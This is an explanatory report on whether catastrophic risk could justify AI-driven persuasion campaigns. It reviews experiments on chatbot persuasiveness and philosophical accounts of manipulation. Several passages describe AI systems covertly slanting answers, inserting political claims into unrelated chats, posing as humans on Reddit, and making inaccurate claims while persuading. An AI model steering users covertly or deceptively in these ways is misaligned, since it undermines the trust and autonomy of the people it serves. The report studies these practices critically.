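# The legitimacy of AI persuasion campaigns justified by catastrophic risk

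## The question and the cases that test it

An AI persuasion campaign is a planned effort to move a population's attitudes in a chosen direction, using artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write the messages or hold the conversations. Governments, companies and parties have long tried to change minds, but software that can argue with each person separately is newer. The question is whether the threat of a catastrophe could ever justify a government or an AI developer in using it on the public. It arises because no country can remove certain dangers alone. If one state stops building a hazardous technology and its rivals carry on, the danger remains and that state may be worse off. Joint action needs agreements, and in a democracy agreements need public support that may not exist.

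A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation. An existential risk is narrower, because the event must end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Besides extinction, Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. Greaves also notes that on one natural definition nobody could be certain, even just after such a takeover, that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might turn out to be short-lived. The discussion of AI persuasion mostly concerns two dangers, an engineered pandemic and loss of control over advanced AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain a system that acts in ways they did not intend.

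### Why public attitudes matter

Suppose that two states are each close to building superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. Each can hold back or race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attach illustrative payoffs to the choice, with higher numbers for outcomes a state prefers:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
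|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| State A races | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Both states like joint restraint best. But a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too (1 against 0), so two states that distrust each other end up with 1 each instead of 10. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The payoffs also determine how much trust is enough. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when p exceeds one ninth, about 11%. If joint restraint were worth only 3, p would have to exceed one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, arrive at the same structure with different numbers, and think cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks.

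If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 2 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the gloomier argument that AI development fits this pattern. It adds that leaders may see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss but catastrophe as a distant possibility, which would intensify the race.

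Two states may be playing one or another of these games depending partly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. It sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale. Under its formulas, if two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, each races regardless of what the other does if it puts that cost below about 1.6. Each pauses regardless if it puts the cost above about 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

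The exact figures deserve little weight, since the 15% rests on surveys of experts who disagree widely. The useful point is that states act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. As evidence that such alarm moves governments, they note that open letters in 2023 were followed by an American executive order, an international summit and new safety institutes. This sequence is suggestive but does not establish that the alarm caused the response.

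In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find something similar for companies. In their model, two firms share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk grows as AI capabilities pull ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can hold in between. The firms in the model know the hazard, whereas real firms and governments argue about it. That argument has become practical. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support.

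A leader who wants restraint may be unable to deliver it, though, because states are not single players. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two boards. Leaders bargain with foreign counterparts on one board and seek ratification from a legislature, interest groups or public opinion on the other. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win ratification at home the "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. If one country's legislature will accept a treaty only with intrusive inspections and the other country's voters will tolerate only light ones, the leaders cannot reach a deal until opinion shifts in at least one country. A leader may also sign in good faith and then lose the ratification vote, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators are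 enough to block a treaty.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 came close to this kind of failure. On 25 July, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts how President Kennedy spent the next two months winning over a fearful public and a divided Senate. Kennedy told aides that getting the treaty through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the campaign by Kennedy and his allies. The Senate approved it by an overwhelming majority. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, gives Norman Cousins, a private citizen, a critical role in the treaty. After the vote, Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, took the breadth of support among senators as evidence of wide public support.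 Persuasion was not the only reason the treaty succeeded. The negotiators had made it acceptable to Moscow by leaving out underground tests, and with them the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

### How an AI campaign differs from older ones

Kennedy could address the whole country on television, but he could not answer each viewer's objections. An AI system can come close to doing both. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, describes a move from static messages to exchanges that respond to a person's beliefs, values and motivations. It attributes the main risk to scale, speed and coordination more than to the force of any single message.

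Advertising works mostly by repeating a few messages to a large audience. Burtell and Woodside point out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that a company cannot film hundreds of personalized versions of a celebrity endorsement. A chatbot, however, can tailor its message to each person. It can also continue a difficult conversation after a human canvasser would give up, for as long as the other person wants to, and can do so with millions of people at once.

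Ordinary advocacy is interactive too, but it needs people to do the talking. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from advanced AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the views of 89 attendees before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, a fifth lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience was self-selected and unusually worried from the start, so the results are weak evidence about the general public, but they do show open advocacy changing minds. To reach a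 million people in the same way, organisers would need more than 11,000 such events and people willing to speak at them.

That need for willing people is a check. A movement has to convince its own volunteers before they convince anyone else, and some of them will soften the message or leave. Burtell and Woodside expect that personalised AI persuasion could remove nearly all humans from the process. A single operator would then set the aim of every conversation, and what people believe might come to depend heavily on the few who administer the systems.

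A persuasion campaign requires a plan in which somebody has chosen in advance which way to move people's beliefs. An AI that simply answers a question is not running a campaign, even when the answer changes somebody's mind. Burtell and Woodside's definition of AI persuasion is broad enough to include such answers, since it covers any process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, intended or not. Campaigns and ordinary answers can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because either could produce the same paragraph about a treaty. Hundreds of millions of people already converse with general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The definition of a campaign covers both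 those that rely on reasons people can inspect and reject and those that rely on deception.

### Effectiveness, results and the right to act

Debates about AI persuasion often shift between three questions: whether a campaign would work, whether its results would be good, and whether the actor would have the right to run it. Answering one does not settle the others.

Whether a campaign works depends on which effect the sponsor wants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A campaign for a treaty might therefore raise support in opinion polls without getting more people to write to their legislators.

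A campaign that works can still turn out badly. The treaty may rest on a mistaken estimate of the danger or benefit its sponsors more than the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the firms already in the lead. The campaign's side effects matter too. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that if people see automated persuasion as damaging to public discourse, its consequences may reach well beyond any change in attitudes.

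Legitimacy is an actor's moral right to exercise a given power over others, which is different from whether exercising it does good. Someone who forges a neighbour's signature on a petition may help an excellent cause and leave the neighbour no worse off, but the neighbour still has grounds for complaint. Conversely, a health ministry may have every right to publish advice that nobody reads. Legitimacy also differs from approval. Surveys can show whether voters find AI outreach acceptable, which is relevant to the moral question but doesn't settle it.

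Catastrophic risk makes this separation harder to maintain. Few people would accept "but it worked" as a defence of deceiving the electorate about a tax reform, but more are tempted to treat success as a justification when the survival of a civilisation is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "vulnerable world", which some future technology will devastate unless states gain unusual powers to prevent it, gives this temptation a serious basis.

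### Four campaigns for one treaty

In each of four hypothetical cases, a sponsor sincerely believes a technology is dangerous, wants to win support for a treaty limiting it, and knows the treaty is short of votes. Because the aim is the same in every case, any difference in the verdicts must come from who runs the campaign and how it treats the people it reaches.

In the case of the *labelled adviser*, a public agency puts a chatbot on its website, with a notice that it is an AI, that the agency runs it and that it argues for the treaty. Nobody has to use it. A citizen who does can raise objections for an hour, get replies fitted to their own worries, and close the window. The agency is spending public money on one side of a question that the legislature has not yet decided.

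The *tilted assistant* is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, letters and news summaries. Its developer quietly adjusts it to favour the treaty. The chatbot can do this without saying anything false, by putting supporting arguments first and describing objections more briefly and flatly. Users came for help with something else and have no reason to suspect that it handles questions about the treaty differently from questions about cooking. The developer may gain or lose if the treaty passes.

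In the *undisclosed messengers* case, AI writes a script for each audience, and the sponsor pays people with followings, such as a fitness instructor or a popular video-game streamer, to present it as their personal opinion. Followers do not learn who paid. They may also conclude that support for the treaty is more widespread than it is, and Burtell and Woodside observe that people tend to conform to what they believe others around them think.

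In the *foreign campaign*, one state covertly tries to persuade voters in another democracy, using AI-run accounts that the voters take for fellow citizens. The treaty would bind both countries and reduce a danger to both. States routinely try to influence each other's domestic politics openly. Putnam mentions Japanese officials visiting the US Congress and British diplomats lobbying Irish-American leaders. Governments have a strong incentive to do this. Widening the range of terms a government's own voters would accept makes a deal easier but weakens its bargaining position, whereas it can only gain from widening the range on the other side. Messages from abroad can produce a backlash, particularly when the audience regards the source as an adversary, and secrecy delays the backlash until someone discovers the campaign.

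This report begins with the evidence on how persuasive AI is and the line between persuasion and manipulation. It then covers the argument for acting when catastrophe threatens, the precedents of wartime propaganda and public health campaigns, and the objection that a government cannot claim a mandate from agreement it has manufactured. The later sections discuss who may run a campaign at all, and what consent, transparency and reversibility (whether a society could later undo the change) would require. The four cases recur throughout, with verdicts at the end.

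## How persuasive AI is

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers pay people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate it again. A control group does not have this conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended up 10 points closer to the chatbot's assigned position than in the control group. Many small shifts or a few large ones could produce it.

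### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on 707 positions in British politics. The manuscript lists 76,977 participants, though the Oxford researcher Felix Simon puts the number at more than 42,000 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved people's opinions 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

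The team measured how much four changes to a model added to its effect:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

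Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. In the method that worked here, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted would shift the person's views most. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model, so a sponsor doesn't need to own the biggest model to run an effective campaign. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier dialogues produced no measurable gain. The developers' own post-training also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the team projects from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

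The team tried eight prompts, which are the instructions an operator gives the model before the conversation starts. The prompt that called for facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods that human campaigners favour, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences at length.

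Personalisation added less than half a point, even when the models had a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and details such as age and party. This counts against the fear, common since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political targeting, that a campaign with enough personal data can find the perfect message for each voter. Tailoring may still matter, because the experiment measured only what the profile added, and a chatbot without a profile can still respond to whatever the person types.

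The quantity of information accounts for much of the difference in persuasiveness between the weaker and stronger versions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw an AI's position as fixed, so they had little reason to try to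 change it. Few people care much about when they exercise, though, and a committed opponent of a treaty might argue as hard with an AI as with a person.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Some of the information that persuaded people was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

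The team also estimated the effects of a system that combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. It would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

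The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model explicitly told to fabricate information became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," says David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce more facts starts to include doubtful ones.

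People did not notice when persuaders made inaccurate claims in the conversations studied in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied. People given more inaccurate claims felt just as well informed as those given fewer, and were persuaded about as much.

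A chatbot's persuasiveness therefore does not depend on whether its claims are true. Suppose an agency campaigning about catastrophic risk overestimates the danger from a technology tenfold. Its chatbot will probably win over about as many people as it would have with the correct figure, so the agency cannot treat their agreement as evidence that it was right. Someone alone with a chatbot also has only their own knowledge to check its claims against, whereas in a public debate an opponent may expose a weak claim.

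A campaign need not lose much influence by being honest. The training that imitated successful dialogues raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points without making the models less persuasive. But fact-checking solves only part of the problem. Much of the case for a treaty consists of contested forecasts, such as the chance of losing control over a superintelligent system, which no fact-checker can settle. The tilted assistant could also pass every check, because it persuades through order and emphasis.

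### Debaters, canvassers and voters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could earn cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. The AI models' lead over 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm was 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

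To try to close the gap, the researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this helped only slightly. Holding the AI to roughly human length and speed helped far more. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

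So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. That advantage may depend on the medium, because people speak much faster than they type. These experiments used only text, so they did not test how AI compares with a canvasser on the doorstep.

The advantage did extend to charitable donations. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that fractions of a pound may reveal little about larger gifts.

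Elections are a harder test than policy questions, because many voters have already picked a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that favoured one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do.

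The American shifts were still modest. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with an AI favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. A treaty campaign's effects might shrink in the same way once the parties had taken sides. The AI moved participants even though they knew it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. The same page quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Two rival campaigns using the same model might therefore differ in accuracy even if both meant to be accurate.

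### From opinions to actions

A treaty's sponsor may need people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

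The versions of the chatbot that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, though with so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The results for individual strategies are better evidence. Giving facts about the issue raised support the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies, including stirring emotion, building up from small commitments and making people anticipate regret, raised signing by 23.7 points.

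The two kinds of persuasion also affected different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. A sponsor who wants a majority in the polls therefore has reason to bring evidence to the undecided, but one who wants letters to senators would do better to talk to sympathisers and has less reason to rely on evidence.

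### Eight weeks of covert steering

In all these experiments, the researchers set up conversations about politics. The tilted assistant would have to find chances to bring up politics while helping people with things like recipes and homework. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so crudely that people noticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

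Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial product and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the users at random. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

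Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average, and here it was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, someone in the middle who moves by 0.36 standard deviations overtakes about 14% of the population, and someone who moves by 0.034 overtakes a little over 1%. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as if it were a ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted 21% of the vote, and the covert campaign shifted about 1%, too little to distinguish from no effect.

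The covert campaign struggled partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was trying to persuade never encountered the subject. That was after the researchers, worried by low exposure, had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

Even when the chatbot had an opening, its sentences mentioning basic income came to only about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Velez and colleagues estimate that even users who received at least one covert argument shifted their views by only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

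Arguing more often or more forcefully would have made the campaign easier to detect. Even this restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but their actual use did not measurably fall.

The most persuasive method demonstrated so far is therefore a sustained conversation in which the AI openly tries to persuade. This is evidence against a developer who defends the tilted assistant by claiming that only secrecy works. The labelled adviser could hold this same kind of conversation.

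However, the open conversation was also longer and more focused, so the experiment does not show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. Another test in the same study helps separate these factors. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some users got a balanced account of social media's pros and cons, while others got a chatbot with hidden instructions to be more positive. The hidden slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, though the subject was different. If a treaty were widely covered in the news and users were asking about it, a slanted assistant might persuade them much more than the main result suggests.

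The developer of a popular chatbot could also train the model to persuade, an advantage over Velez and colleagues, who changed only their chatbot's instructions. But they chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

### From the laboratory to the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of effects from AI persuasion. Such effects should be visible by now if AI can beat champion debaters and every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The subtitle on Tadepalli's site gives the explanation: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

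Simon agrees that the models are persuasive but thinks the difficulty lies in getting people's attention. AI would save campaigns a useful amount of money, though hardly enough to give them a new kind of power. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

Linch reaches a similar conclusion using a broader definition of persuasion, which includes deception, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe. Linch places current AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional, giving more weight to its modest visible impact than to the experiments. But Linch also sees reasons why laboratory results might understate how persuasive AI is. Published studies lag behind the newest models, and ethical rules prevent researchers from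 testing the methods an unscrupulous operator would use. In a covert experiment on Reddit, AI accounts that lied about who they were did better than more controlled tests had suggested.

The lack of visible effects is good evidence against very large ones, since someone would have noticed if AI campaigns were swinging national votes by 15 points. It is weaker evidence against small effects, because a shift of one or two points in a real election is hard to detect and trace to a particular cause, especially if the campaign was secret.

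The two sides are also partly discussing different things. The experiments measure how much a conversation changes people's views, but a campaign's total effect also depends on how many people have one, which is mostly what the sceptics are talking about. Few people seem to seek out such conversations. In a week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

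Suppose one voter in twenty tries the labelled adviser and it shifts 21% of their votes, as the open conversation about basic income did. About 1% of votes across the whole electorate would shift, roughly what the covert campaign achieved among its users in eight weeks. This estimate is probably too high. People who choose to discuss a treaty with a government chatbot are likely to follow politics closely, and such people are harder to persuade. The 21% also comes from a survey taken straight after the conversation, and these effects fade over the following months.

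AI campaigns could reach more people as chatbot use grows. For now, an open AI campaign might win a treaty the public support it needs if it is only about a percentage point short, but there is no good evidence that AI persuasion would overturn a large, settled majority against the treaty.

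## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

A chatbot can move someone's opinion by 10 points with a good argument, a false statistic or a well-timed appeal to guilt, and the rating scales in persuasion experiments would record the same change each time. The method still matters for the ethics of a campaign. People whom a campaign tricks or frightens into an opinion have a complaint that people who weighed an argument and accepted it mostly lack, even if an AI supplied the argument. Philosophers disagree about exactly what that complaint is.

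### Kinds of influence

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna borrows a definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On this definition, Anna rationally persuades Ben to support a treaty if she causes him to support it only by giving him reasons, he changes his mind because he recognises some of those reasons, and she intends all of this. If Ben switched just because he heard which side Anna was on, she would have influenced him without rationally persuading him. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no intentions, so when a chatbot gives the reasons, the persuader is whoever operates it.

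Coercion changes a person's options, usually by attaching a threat to one of them. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. A nudge changes how the options are presented but not the options themselves. Manipulation is harder to define because it covers tactics with no obvious common feature. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten tactics that people use when giving reasons has failed, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt and the threat of withdrawing friendship.

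Influence can fall between rational persuasion and coercion without seeming manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview is neither arguing nor threatening, and few people would call that manipulative.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

If manipulation is the opposite of reasoning with someone, it might be defined as influence that bypasses their reason, but this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Read strictly, it would cover a subliminal advertisement that worked as well as people imagine, but it misses most everyday manipulation. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it first. A looser version that covers any non-rational influence would include a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, which may tell smokers nothing new but does not seem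 manipulative.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which works on people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The tilted assistant fits this description well. But some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, cites a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels out of guilt, even though she can see what he is doing.

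Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. This requirement makes the wrong depend on how alert the target is, and it encourages governments to train the public to spot manipulation when they should be restraining manipulators.

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For example, beliefs should be true, and fear should be proportionate to the danger. This trickery account explains Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and groundless jealousy. It does not easily explain a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the worn-down parent may give in without any false belief or misplaced emotion.

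Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether manipulation means inducing an emotion that the influencer considers faulty or one that is faulty given the facts. This disagreement is serious for campaigns about catastrophic risk. A sponsor might sincerely but wrongly believe that a technology has a one in five chance of destroying civilisation, and terrify the public about it. The sponsor has manipulated nobody by the first standard, because the sponsor thinks terror is the right response, but has manipulated many people by the second, although the mistake may not be discovered for decades.

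Nagging is easier to explain as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would otherwise be upset. Undisclosed messengers might exert this kind of pressure if followers came to fear being the only dissenters in their group. But Iago manipulates Othello without such pressure, so pressure cannot be all there is to manipulation, and most philosophers who discuss it do not claim otherwise.

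The accounts can be combined by defining manipulation as influence that tricks people, pressures them or bypasses their reason. This definition covers the examples but doesn't explain why they belong together. It also complicates the remedy, since telling users that a chatbot is arguing for a treaty addresses hidden influence but not guilt-tripping.

Under Klenk's single test, a person manipulates someone if they try to make them do, think or feel something through a chosen method, without caring whether that method reveals any reasons the target may have for doing so. The test concerns why the manipulator chose the method, so it can be met even when the manipulator cares a great deal about the target or the target has excellent reasons. Janice's father meets it because he would have used guilt whether or not it helped her judge the danger of New York.

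This account has the advantage of covering manipulation that nobody planned. A company may let software test versions of a web page and keep whichever retains the most subscribers. If the winning version makes it exhausting to cancel, the company has manipulated its customers without intending to trick anyone.

The same reasoning applies to the training method from the previous section, which picks the draft reply expected to persuade best. Because the method selects replies only for their effect, it is manipulative by Klenk's test even if the chosen reply consists entirely of sound evidence.

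That verdict may seem too harsh, and critics can object that the account makes nearly all selling manipulative. The smartly dressed candidate probably counts as manipulative too. Klenk replies that manipulation is not always wrong, and is often permissible when parents do it to small children. This reply preserves the definition but leaves most of the moral question open, since a campaign's sponsor could admit to manipulation and ask what was wrong with it.

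### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), define a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers by putting fruit at eye level, but not by removing cake from the menu.

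Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, object to influence that exploits flaws in human decision-making, but not to governments informing people or reasoning with them. Some evidence suggests, for instance, that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who chooses the first wording to get agreement is shaping the patient's decision rather than giving a reason for it. Hausman and Welch think this weakens people's control over their own deliberation, and so threatens liberty in a broad sense even though every option remains open.

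Bovens (2009) argues in *The Ethics of Nudge* that a customer who takes an apple because it was nearest has not acted on any reason for eating apples, so the choice is not fully the customer's own. Bovens also worries that people who get used to being nudged will take less responsibility for their own welfare.

Defenders of nudging reply that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who cannot avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded underground train. That does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a chatbot's developer has to put some argument about a treaty first, but this does not excuse choosing the order to win votes.

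The usual defence of nudging also applies poorly to a treaty campaign. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off by their own standards, and many cafeteria customers would say they want to eat more fruit. Citizens disagree about whether there should be a treaty, so campaigners cannot claim that they are only helping people do what they already want. The cafeteria customer can also still see the cake, but someone who asks the tilted assistant about the treaty may never learn how strong the objections are.

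### Good motives and true conclusions

Even if the treaty is a good idea and its sponsor wants only to protect people, the sponsor's methods may still be unacceptable. Few philosophers accept that manipulation is unobjectionable when it benefits its target, as it would be if harm to the target were the only thing wrong with it. Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that people can be victims of manipulation even when they do what they have good reason to do, because the manipulator has led them to do it for a bad reason. For example, a voter who supports a good treaty out of groundless panic would have supported a bad one just as readily.

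A good motive can still affect whether manipulation is justified overall. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would excuse this, so many philosophers regard manipulation as a wrong that stronger considerations can outweigh. On this view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work as well. Voters have a stronger claim to honesty than the terrorist, who planted the bomb and is keeping its location secret. A sponsor also has honest methods available, because open conversation works well.

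### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

An AI campaign with a true conclusion, a good motive and a respectable method might look like the experiment behind DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

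The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up on the doubtful side of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. When participants named a conspiracy that really happened, the AI did not reduce their belief in it.

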